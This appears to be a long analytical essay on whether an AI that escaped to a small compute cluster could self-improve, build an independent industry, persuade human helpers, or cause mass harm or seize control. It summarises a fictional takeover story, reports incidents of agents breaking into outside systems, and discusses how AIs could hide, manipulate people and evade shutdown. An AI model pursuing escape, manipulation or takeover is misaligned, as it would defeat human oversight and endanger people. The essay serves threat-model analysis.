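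In an earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes treated the brain as a good upper limit on the compute needed, but acknowledged the view that the first human-level AIs would need the world's biggest clusters. Both could be true, since the brain shows how much compute is enough once efficient algorithms have been found, and finding them could take far more. An escaped AI would need most of its compute for that search, and others with more chips could finish it sooner.

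People also disagree about how much software can improve. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argues that brains are already reasonably efficient, so AI is unlikely to improve on them enormously. One commenter on that post expected software alone to bring a 10-fold to 1,000-fold improvement before further progress required new hardware. Even a 1,000-fold improvement would only give the small cluster as much effective compute as the leading project has today. Another commenter replied that similar arguments would seem to rule out people's huge advantage over chimpanzees.

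### Discoveries that needed only a few chips

Past research gives more direct evidence of what people can find with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and worked out the compute used in the papers that introduced them. About half needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which one H100 could do in little more than a day.

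A quarter of the innovations needed almost no total computation, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Researchers could check that the answer was still right without training a whole model, although some of these tests briefly needed many chips at once. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These figures make research on a small cluster look more feasible, but they leave out much of the work. They cover published successes, but not the failed ideas or the later tests that showed which successes still worked in large models. They also exclude discoveries that closed companies kept secret. However, the researchers had no strong reason to save compute. People or AIs with few chips could design smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

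The computing power needed for a typical innovation is also rising. It roughly doubled each year, faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, Barnett calculates, the median innovation in 2028 will use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and those that need substantial computation will typically take 10^24 operations. An escaped AI with 2,000 chips could complete one such project in two weeks. If nine ideas failed for every one that worked, each success would take almost five months.

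Experiments that need few chips also help everyone else. If half of all useful discoveries need only eight chips, the leading project can pursue 1,000 times as many of them at once as the escaped AI can. A shortage of good ideas would favour the small cluster, because extra chips are of little use to a project that has nothing worth testing.

The possibility that dangerous research could be done on few chips has influenced at least one proposed treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to developing more capable AI. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. In 2025, 16 H100s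 cost about $500,000.

Sixteen H100s could do 10^22 operations in about 18 days, but would need five years to do 10^24. They are also just enough to run one copy of a model with a trillion weights. So the limit would make secret training at a dangerous scale very slow, but would not stop someone from running a stolen model.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They do not claim that anyone could start an intelligence explosion with 17 chips. They would also restrict research on algorithms, since better methods would let each permitted training run produce a more capable model. An escaped AI would ignore the research restriction, but with 2,000 chips it would have 125 times the permitted number, and inspectors would be looking for clusters of that size.

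### What AI adds to research in 2026

AI companies report that AI is already speeding up their research. But Tadepalli points out that each company publishes different statistics, and that it is unclear whether these are the ones that matter for forecasting an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu give a 2025 example of AI speeding up AI research, in which AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent built on a language model, found better algorithms that cut the time needed to train language models by 1%.

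If the companies' reports are right, language models may become more than the ordinary research tools that Byrnes expects. But these companies have vast computing power. Anthropic, for example, was using about 600 times as many chips at the end of 2025 as the escaped AI in the example. Anthropic also has a large research staff who can choose between the AI's ideas and do the work it still can't. With λ at 0.5, having 1/600 of the compute would by itself slow research about 24-fold, so even a tenfold speed-up from AI would not make up for it.

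Faster progress also doesn't prove that progress can keep accelerating without more chips and people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a rough test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For progress to keep accelerating with all other inputs fixed, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper estimates a gain of around 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on what engineers report about their own work.

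That estimate, published in September 2026, is rough, and the gain per point has been increasing. It could pass 15% soon, or may already have at a company that does not publish its figures. Companies can also misjudge how close they are. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself. A developer could therefore enter a period of rapid progress while still relying on its staff for some of the work. An AI that escaped at that point would lose both the staff's help and the developer's chips.

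Even if an AI managed to improve itself on a small cluster, the improvement might be limited. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes narrow skill at optimising AI systems from the broader abilities that matter in the rest of the economy. Making software run faster is among the easiest research to do on few chips, because the AI can measure the result at once. Halving its running costs ten times would let an escaped AI run about 1,000 times as many copies on the same 2,000 chips, but those copies might be no better at persuading people, running a business or designing a weapon.

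## Building an industrial base that does not depend on people

An AI that improved itself on a small cluster would still rely on people for electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips. On rented or hijacked servers, the building's owner already arranges all of these. But people can cut them off, and would have strong reason to if the AI openly acted against them. To survive that, the AI would need its own power stations, machines that could repair other machines, a supply of materials, and eventually its own chip factories.

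Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND reached a similar conclusion in 2025, when they studied whether an AI could cause human extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the AI would fail unless it had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without human support. The last condition matters because an AI that killed most people would also lose the staff who run its power stations and data centres. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world at all.

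In the discussion of *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, one participant objects that an AI already in control of people could make them do its work, and would be in no hurry to replace them. This is a fair objection to the claim that an AI must be able to do without people before it can take over. It applies less to an escaped AI, because an AI with a thousandth of a leading project's compute is far from controlling any government. Such an AI would have to avoid open conflict until it either had enough people on its side or could do without them.

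### The last few percent

Industrial closure is the share of an industrial system's parts, energy and repairs that it can produce without outside supply. Much of the research on it concerns the Moon, where every missing part has to come by rocket. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) models a robotic lunar industry that starts with a few tonnes of equipment from Earth and gradually becomes able to make everything itself. The researchers call nearly full closure vastly easier than full closure, because making electronics and computer chips takes heavy, sophisticated equipment that would use up much of the industry's resources.

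Their first set of machines weighs about 7.7 tonnes, and by their figures only about 390 kilograms of that, or 5%, is electronics. An industry that made everything except the electronics would therefore have 95% closure by weight, but it could not build a working excavator or robot without electronics from outside.

A small shortfall matters little while the industry is small, but it grows at the same rate as the industry.

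| Share of machinery made locally, by weight | Outside supplies needed to build 1,000 tonnes | Outside supplies needed to build a billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 tonnes | 100 million tonnes |
| 95% | 50 tonnes | 50 million tonnes |
| 99% | 10 tonnes | 10 million tonnes |
| 99.9% | 1 tonne | 1 million tonnes |

An AI could stockpile the missing parts in advance, but each further doubling of the industry would require a stockpile twice as large. Metzger and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of a lunar industry. If the industry never became able to make chips, the chips alone would become too expensive to launch from Earth within a few decades.

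Other designs do not attempt full closure. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* describes a 2021 proposal for a factory that makes its own simple machines and imports most of the complicated ones. The RepRap, a 3D printer designed to print its own parts, shows how far working machines had got by the time of *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016). Its first version could print half of its plastic parts, but none of its metal parts or electronics. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) explains that closure is easier with simple technology, since every exotic material needs its own supply. The lunar machines it describes would still need some material from asteroids to become fully self-sufficient.

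Weight is also a misleading measure of closure. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, points out that surplus steel cannot replace missing electronics or measuring instruments, so an industry must be able to replace each essential class of equipment separately. Even an industry that recycles all its metal may be unable to replace its recycling machines.

Metzger and colleagues planned to reach full closure in stages. The share of electronics made on the Moon would rise from 90% in the third generation of machines to 95%, 99% and finally 100% in the sixth. Robots would build the first lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, using chips sent from Earth. The percentages are targets the researchers entered in a spreadsheet, so they are not evidence that anyone could meet them. The researchers expected the first lunar chips to be much cruder than those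 made on Earth but good enough for lunar machinery.

Crude chips would be a much bigger problem for an industry run by a large AI model. An ordinary desktop processor from around 2000 did very roughly 10^9 operations a second, about a millionth as many as an H100. One copy of a trillion-weight model takes 16 H100s, so it would need about 16 million of these processors and hundreds of megawatts of electricity. Chips designed for AI would do better even with old manufacturing methods, but the gap is very large. Unlike a human workforce, which can keep going without a chip factory, an AI workforce runs on the product that is hardest to make.

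### Feedback loops in chips and robots

An AI that could design and make chips without human help might expand the chip industry at an accelerating rate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops in hardware, in addition to the one in software. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, and these run more and better AI, which improves the chips further. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and machinery that supply them, and the extra chips run more AI.

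| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Work that AI takes over | Research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | All labour for building and running chip factories |
| Main delay | Many months, to refit factories and make the new chips | Years, to build new factories |
| Chance that progress accelerates from this loop alone | About 65% | About 80% |
| Room for growth in compute before physical limits | About a million-fold | About 100,000-fold using energy on Earth |

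Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out anything people might do to stop the process, such as regulation or war. Forethought expects AI to automate chip production last, because the work is so varied and much of it is physical.

Neither loop helps an AI on a small cluster much. It might design an excellent chip, but it would have to get someone to manufacture it. The companies needed to do that are spread across the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Whoever already owns the factories would benefit first from better designs.

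Robots are the other part of the loop, since they would have to build the factories. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes a possible expansion in three stages. First, AI directs human workers and raises physical output perhaps tenfold by making them and their firms more productive. Then robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. Finally, very small machines build things faster than large ones can. The first stage relies entirely on people, so an AI hostile to people would have to reach the second.

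Davidson and Hadshar estimate the speed of the second stage in two ways, assuming that AI can control robots as well as people control their bodies. The first starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half that of its buildings and equipment. If all of that went into more factories, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might make this 2 to 4 times faster. The second starts from a humanoid robot, which costs about $100,000 and might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. Building factories for so many robots would be slow and expensive, which lengthens this estimate. They settle on about a year for the first doubling, although their appendix ends with "a few years". They call the paper a rough research note.

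*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a similar payback calculation to suggest that the number of robots might double within months. But payback measures how soon a robot's owner could afford to buy another from a manufacturer. An escaped AI that expanded this way would depend on human suppliers, who could stop selling to it.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) avoids this problem by counting what each industry needs from the others. He used the US government's tables for 402 industries in 2017, replaced human labour with robots and chips, and calculated how fast such an economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. In his model, output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. If only half the output was reinvested, doubling took 20 months. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips made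 little difference.

Binder's calculation is the best evidence that yearly doubling needs no new technology, but it describes a complete economy in which all 402 industries are already automated. Starting from today's economy, he expects total output to take several years to double, because robots and the machine tools for making them are scarce. Introducing an interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), Vasco Grilo comments that this work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. An escaped AI would also have to build its industry without the open investment boom that Binder assumes.

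### From a thousand tonnes to a billion

Suppose an AI starts with 1,000 tonnes of machinery, the weight of about 25 fully loaded lorries, and builds up to a billion tonnes, roughly half the weight of the steel the world makes in a year. That is a million-fold increase, or about 20 doublings (2^20 is 1,048,576). It would take 20 years at one doubling a year, or 20 months at one a month.

The lunar research shows how uncertain the doubling time is. Metzger and colleagues' first set of machines would make 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. They assume the next set must be 2.5 times as heavy, or about 19 tonnes, because early lunar metals would be weak. Producing it would take a little over nine months. Turyshev recalculated the output with slower printers, fewer hours of sunlight and a fifth of the parts failing inspection, and got 2.24 tonnes a year, so the same set would take 8.6 years. The slower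 printing speed was close to what commercial printers could do when Metzger and colleagues wrote.

| Basis for the doubling time | One doubling | Twenty doublings at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The world's stock of robots, most recent doubling | 6 years | 120 years |
| Lunar machines, Turyshev's harsher case | 8.6 years | 171 years |
| Lunar machines, original figures | 9.4 months | 16 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, first doubling | About 1 year | 20 years |
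| Binder, complete automated economy | 1 to 2 years | 20 to 40 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, eventual speed | Days or weeks | Weeks or months |

The two lunar rows assume that somebody else supplies the electronics, and count only the time needed to make the parts.

Growth could also speed up, because costs fall as an industry gains experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If the first doubling took a year, all 20 doublings would take two to seven years. Davidson and Hadshar base the eventual speed on animals such as fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that evolution may not have found the fastest possible design, so machines might multiply even faster.

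Those later speeds do little to help an industry that starts with 1,000 tonnes. Costs fall as cumulative world production grows, and another 1,000 tonnes of ordinary machinery would add almost nothing to that total. The AI would have to speed up its first several doublings through better engineering, which requires experiments, or wait until its industry was large enough to learn much from its own output.

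Wear also slows growth. In Turyshev's formula, an industry's growth rate is *β* × *u* − *δ*, where *u* is the rate at which it can produce new plant, *β* is the share of that output it reinvests and *δ* is the share of its plant that wears out each year. An industry that would double every year with no wear and full reinvestment has *u* = 0.69. If a tenth of its plant wears out annually, it doubles every 14 months and needs 23 years for the 20 doublings. If it also has to spend half its output on defence, concealment and running the AI, each doubling takes 2.8 years and the total rises to 56 years. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for humanoid robots, whose population can sustain its own growth only if they build replacements faster than they wear out. That part of the model is hypothetical because no production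 data exist for robots that build robots.

Chipmaking does not scale down well, yet the arithmetic also treats a small industry as a scaled-down version of a large one. One of the most advanced lithography machines weighs at least about 150 tonnes, which would be a large part of the AI's first 1,000 tonnes, and it is useless without hundreds of other machines and very pure chemicals. The AI would almost certainly need chips from outside for the first several doublings.

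Even if the AI doubled its industrial base every year, it would not overtake people who were automating too. Existing industry has many billions of tonnes of buildings and equipment, and if both sides doubled every year, the ratio between them would stay the same. A 20-year plan therefore makes sense only if people choose not to automate or something has stopped them.

### Where the first machines and workers would come from

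Few robots are available to start with. Zaccone and colleagues estimate that the world had about 10,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At 60 kilograms each, they would weigh 600 tonnes in total. There are millions of industrial robot arms, but most are fixed to factory floors and repeat a single task.

Today's robots also need a lot of help. Turyshev describes a laboratory experiment on Earth in which three robots took about 100 hours of operation to assemble a metre-scale structure from identical pieces. He found no demonstration of a group of robots maintaining each other in space. He also calculates that if 100 robots each needed one half-hour intervention a day, they would take up 50 hours of operator time daily. An AI could do much of that supervision, but people would have to deal with whatever its robots could not reach or repair.

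The obvious source of workers is therefore people, as in Joshua Clymer's 2025 story *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. An AI called U3 secretly copies itself out of a fictional company, OpenEye. The copies work with the original, which stays at OpenEye and keeps improving on the company's chips. U3 then finds criminal groups and cults that it can easily manipulate, and protects them from an attack in June 2026 that kills a large part of the population. These groups help it set up industrial bases, which rebuild faster than the remaining people can, and U3 has won by the end of the year.

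Those dates have passed without any such attack, but the story's assumptions are still useful to examine. U3 avoids the shortage of compute by never really leaving the company, so the story is mostly about a rogue internal deployment with outside branches. It also assumes that advanced robots already exist and that hundreds or thousands of people will follow an AI's orders without exposing it. U3's industry has only six months to grow, so even if it doubled every month, 1,000 tonnes would become only 64,000. U3 can win with so little industry because its opponents have lost most of theirs. Its helpers can also use the machines, spare parts and chips left behind, so U3 does not need anything close to full closure during those months. It would still have to reach full closure before those supplies ran out, or keep its human helpers indefinitely.

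An AI that wanted to build up its industry before any conflict would have to keep people from stopping it. A thousand tonnes of machinery would fit in an ordinary warehouse, but electricity would soon become a problem. Metzger and colleagues' machines use about 8.4 kilowatts per tonne. A factory on Earth might need more or less, but at that rate the power required would grow like this:

| Doublings | Machinery | Electricity |
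|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 tonnes | 8.4 megawatts |
| 5 | 32,000 tonnes | 270 megawatts |
| 10 | About 1 million tonnes | 8.6 gigawatts |
| 20 | About 1 billion tonnes | 8,800 gigawatts |

Five doublings would take as much power as a large data centre, ten would take the output of eight or nine nuclear reactors, and twenty would take more than twice the electricity the world now generates. The AI would also need mines, roads and large deliveries of materials, all of which outsiders would notice far more easily than a program on a rented server.

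An escaped AI might not have to hide the machines, however, if it could hide who controlled them. An automated factory owned by a company with human directors would look like any other investment. Binder thinks a country that allowed full automation would become vastly richer within a few years, so at least one government would probably permit it. People might then build the whole industry themselves, and an AI could wait and then try to take control of it.

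This seems much easier than building an industry in secret, but it favours the AIs that companies and governments choose to run their factories, which would mostly be models from the leading projects. An AI that had escaped to a small cluster would have to break into the industry, win over the AIs in charge of it, or deceive the owners, while better-equipped AIs were presumably guarding it.

### How long the existing chips would last

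An AI cut off from new chips would have to rely on those it already had until its own factories could replace them. How long data-centre chips last under constant use is uncertain. Cloud companies usually write off their servers over about five or six years, but that is an accounting convention, and many older chips still work.

Suppose that 10% of the AI's chips fail each year. If it starts with 2,000, it has about 700 left after ten years and 240 after twenty, when it could still run 15 copies of a trillion-weight model. If 20% fail each year, it has about 215 after ten years and 23 after twenty, enough for one copy. It could make the chips last longer by leaving some switched off as spares, but it would get less work done. Pumps, power supplies and network equipment also fail, and any of these failures could stop a server whose chips still work.

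So a small cluster might keep an AI running for a decade or two, about as long as 20 doublings would take at one a year. But each year the AI would have fewer chips to direct an industry twice as large. It starts with two H100-equivalents per tonne of machinery, and to keep that ratio at a billion tonnes it would need 2 billion, about 40 times as many as now exist. Larger factories would probably need less supervision per tonne, and simpler chips could control most of the machines. Yet at the original ratio, even an AI that seized every AI chip in the world would run short before its fifteenth doubling. By then it would have to be making advanced chips in large numbers, which Metzger and colleagues' plan leaves almost until the end.

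## Whether a small cluster is enough for catastrophe without catching up

An AI that never caught up with the leading projects would still have the abilities it had when it escaped. Whether those would be enough depends on the kind of catastrophe. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about a tenth of the world's population, or roughly 800 million people, but leaves humanity able to recover. They call it existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, because everyone had died or some power had taken permanent control.

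Three outcomes are worth distinguishing for an AI with few chips. Mass harm means killing or injuring very many people. Lasting disruption means doing enough damage for long enough to prevent recovery or make a pause in AI development impossible. Permanent control means holding power over the world that nobody can take back.

| Outcome | What the AI has to do | For how long | Compute it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
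| Mass harm | Succeed once | Until the harm is under way | Possibly very little |
| Lasting disruption | Survive the response and keep causing damage | Months or years | Enough to keep copies running that defenders cannot remove |
| Permanent control | Overcome everyone who could resist, and stay ahead of them | Indefinitely | Probably about as much as its opponents have |

### Attacking takes less than ruling

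An attacker chooses the moment and the target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time. In *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, gives the example of software, where an attacker needs only one flaw and the defenders have to find them all.

A simple model shows how much this could offset a shortage of chips. Suppose an escaped AI and the defenders search the same software for serious flaws, and each side's chance of finding any given flaw first is proportional to its compute. With a thousandth of the defenders' compute, the AI would find an average of one flaw in every 1,001 first. The table gives the chance that it finds at least one flaw before the defenders do. In the last column, the defenders use only 1% of their compute for the search.

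| Serious flaws | Defenders search with 1,000 times the AI's compute | Defenders search with 10 times the AI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 61% |
| 100 | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Practically certain |

So a large advantage in compute protects people only if they use it for defence and there are not too many flaws. The model overstates the attacker's chances in one way, because finding a single flaw is far from causing a catastrophe. If an attack needed five independent successes, each with a 63% chance, it would work only about 10% of the time, and every failure could alert somebody.

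Some harms also spread by themselves, as epidemics and computer worms do, so the damage does not depend on how many chips the attacker has. The WannaCry worm spread widely without any AI, but its victims recovered. To cause lasting disruption, an AI would have to keep attacking while defenders learned from each attack.

Control is much harder for a small force. An AI that seized power would become the defender and would have to foresee every attempt to remove it, because a single success would end its control. A commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay sceptical of AI doom, thinks a single AI would have to be better than the vast majority of human and AI agents to control the world. The commenter considers this extremely unlikely because specialists outperform generalists. Another participant replies that, given enough time, even unspecialised AIs could overtake the most specialised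 people. That may be true of AI in general, but an escaped AI on a small cluster would also have to overtake specialised AIs with a thousand times as many chips, and those AIs would gain more from the extra time.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that taking control may require killing few people. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to pursue its other goals.

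The Dutch example shows that people surrender well before an enemy has killed them all. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could clearly continue the attack. An escaped AI could threaten harm, and a government might offer it chips or safety to prevent that harm. Occupying a country or enforcing its orders for years would be much harder for the AI, and its opponents would learn more about it from each threat.

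A small cluster therefore seems much more likely to be enough for mass harm than for control. Even mass harm requires several things to be true:

- The model is already capable enough when it escapes.
- The main obstacle is thinking, which an AI can do on its own chips, and not physical work.
- Defenders with far more compute do not respond in time.

### What current models can do

According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That assessment predates the Hugging Face break-in, in which agents gained access to real systems and went undetected for days. It also addresses only loss of control,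 so a model could fall short in all five abilities and still do serious harm.

The evidence of dangerous ability is strongest for cyberattacks. In December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, warning that frontier models change the risks for every organisation. The AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An escaped model's lead in cyber skills over models anyone can download may therefore be only about half a year.

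It is less clear that cyberattacks alone could kill people on a catastrophic scale. Anthropic left them out of the main threats in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks the company needs to deal with them anyway. They matter partly because an escaped AI could use them to get things such as money, chips and equipment.

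For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic distinguishes help with known weapons from the rarer expertise needed to create new ones. It treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help with known weapons but judges that the model falls short of the level for new ones, though this is much less clear than it was for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short, but notes that the finding depends heavily on the subjective judgement of a few experts. One of the automated tests may also have failed to show the model's full ability.

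SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, reviewed the older Claude Opus 4.6. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that SecureBio rated the risk of a catastrophe with known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk with new weapons as low but with substantial uncertainty.

These findings apply only partly to an escaped AI. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons concerns a well-resourced team of people that uses the model in place of rare experts, and an AI on a rented server has no such team. A model below the threshold probably could not do the work alone, and even one above it might need people's help. But an escaped AI running on somebody else's chips would lack the biological safeguards that Anthropic includes when it releases its models. It might also be an unreleased model, more capable than any that outsiders have reviewed.

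After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The change reflects greater uncertainty about what its models might do, not a finding that any of them could cause a catastrophe from a small cluster.

### How hard each route to extinction is

RAND's 2025 study is the most direct test of whether clever planning would be enough. Vermeer and his colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it, considering only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Vermeer summarised the results in Scientific American.

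| Route | Conclusion | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Would probably not cause extinction, even with all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| Disease | A plausible extinction threat | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Deliberate climate change | Possible, though ordinary warming would not be enough | A huge industrial effort that would have to escape international monitoring |

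The team thought that every route would be immensely challenging and that none could happen by accident. Every route involves physical systems that an AI would first have to control, so limited intelligence is not the only obstacle. This is some of the better evidence against the idea that an AI could destroy humanity by reasoning alone on a few servers.

But extinction is a far higher bar than mass harm. Vermeer calculates that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and he thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack could therefore kill billions without causing extinction. He describes a nuclear war started by AI as cataclysmic even though it would probably leave survivors. The full RAND study considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war and, as the Existential Risk Observatory points out, treats two of them as serious risks.

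The Observatory also objects that RAND chose the three routes itself and that a much more intelligent AI might think of others. That is possible, but nobody can check it, and a new route would still need equipment, materials and someone or something to do the work. The Observatory's more practical objection is that an AI would not have to wait for capable robots if it could hire people or persuade them to help.

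### Persuading people to help

AI is already better than skilled people at changing minds in a text conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. AI shifted people's views on British policy questions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted views by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. None of the 275 people who competed in these debates did better than the AI's average.

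In another of the experiments, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true.

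A small cluster could easily produce that much text, and the AI would run out of willing listeners long before it needed more chips. Conversations in the debates typically lasted 14 minutes, so one agent working without a break could hold about 100 a day, and 2,000 agents could hold about 200,000.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, show how much this matters. They recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot they had built. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

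The covert version failed mostly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of its participants had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news and suggested topics to discuss, and by the end 60% had encountered it. Participants were paid to use the chatbot at least ten times a week. An escaped AI would have no such audience unless people adopted it as an assistant, and the leading projects already have far more users.

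The effects of persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A separate check on donations after about four and a half months found no remaining effect.

Together, the studies suggest that an AI on a small cluster probably could not quietly persuade a whole population to support its aims. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could recruit a few helpers. It would need to find only a handful of suitable people among thousands, and a task that takes a day does not require lasting loyalty. But nobody in these experiments had to join anything dangerous or illegal, which is very different from giving away a few pence. An AI with money might find it easier to pay people for ordinary-looking work without explaining its purpose.

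### Defenders with a thousand times the chips

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that stories of AI takeover give the attacker powerful technology and everyone else only today's technology. If the strongest AI could cover the world's forests and fields with factories by 2030, he says, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. This objection applies even more strongly to an escaped AI on a small cluster, which would probably be far from the strongest.

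The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has discussed a related idea, the strategy-stealing assumption. If people have AIs that reliably share their aims, those AIs can copy any strategy a rogue AI uses to gain power, so the outcome depends mainly on who has more resources. A rogue AI with a thousandth of the chips should then end up with something like a thousandth of the influence. This is a good reason to doubt that it could gain control, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could cause mass harm, because defenders cannot undo an attack by copying it.

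Extra compute also speeds up the defenders' response only up to a point. Suppose a response takes 100 days, with 20 days of analysis and design and 80 days of testing, manufacturing and installation. If a thousand times as much compute made the analysis and design a thousand times faster, the response would still take just over 80 days. Hiscott and Hendrycks similarly argue that AI could help to develop a vaccine, but that this would still take a long time and many people would die waiting. They also expect it to take years to make computer systems secure enough to contain AI reliably.

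Physical work slows the attacker too, so the same bottleneck that delays a vaccine might stop an AI from doing harm. But an attacker can do its slow work in secret before anyone knows there is a threat, while most defenders start afterwards. Defences built in advance, such as Buterin's filters and sensors, remove much of that advantage. They would also work against an escaped AI, a terrorist group or a government. They only help if someone pays for them in time, though, and the leading projects' larger supply of chips does not guarantee that.

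*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that AIs working for defenders also have to obey the law, which attackers can ignore. A defender may know how to repair a million vulnerable machines, for example, but need each owner's permission. The post also argues that an attacker who won decisively in any one area could break the whole defence. It recommends several imperfect layers of protection and concludes that the balance is uncertain.

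Changing the law is slow too. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the US government suspend work on models that present an "imminent catastrophic risk". Like the kill switch bill, it would do little about copies already running elsewhere.

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, adds that people may not trust their own AIs enough to let them fight back. AI companies have since had their first incidents of agents breaking into outside systems, which have probably made such trust harder to justify. A defence with a thousand times the compute could still be slower than the attack if people insist on approving every step, but handing the whole defence to AIs risks causing the loss of control that people are trying to prevent.

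A participant in a Washington exercise based on *AI 2027* describes this dilemma in *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?*. When an AI went rogue, the players tried to shut it down by unplugging all the servers internationally, but they took a few months to secure everything. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end the players largely agreed they had lost, partly because they had also switched off every AI that could have competed with it.

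The exercise shows how a drastic shutdown could eliminate the defenders' advantage. It is weak evidence that a few computers are enough for an AI to take control, because the game assumed that the hidden AI was already superintelligent and the players only judged what it would probably do next. A few computers would run only a handful of copies of an ordinary 2026 model. Greenblatt gives three reasons why a sufficiently capable escaped AI could be lethal: attack might be much easier than defence, people might spend too little on defence, or AIs might have some structural advantage.

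### Why an AI might harm the people it depends on

An AI that needs people for power, repairs and new chips has a strong reason not to kill them. If its goals would take longer to achieve than its existing hardware would last, an industrial collapse would defeat them. This is probably the best reason to expect a capable, patient AI on a small cluster to avoid mass harm, even if it cared nothing for human life.

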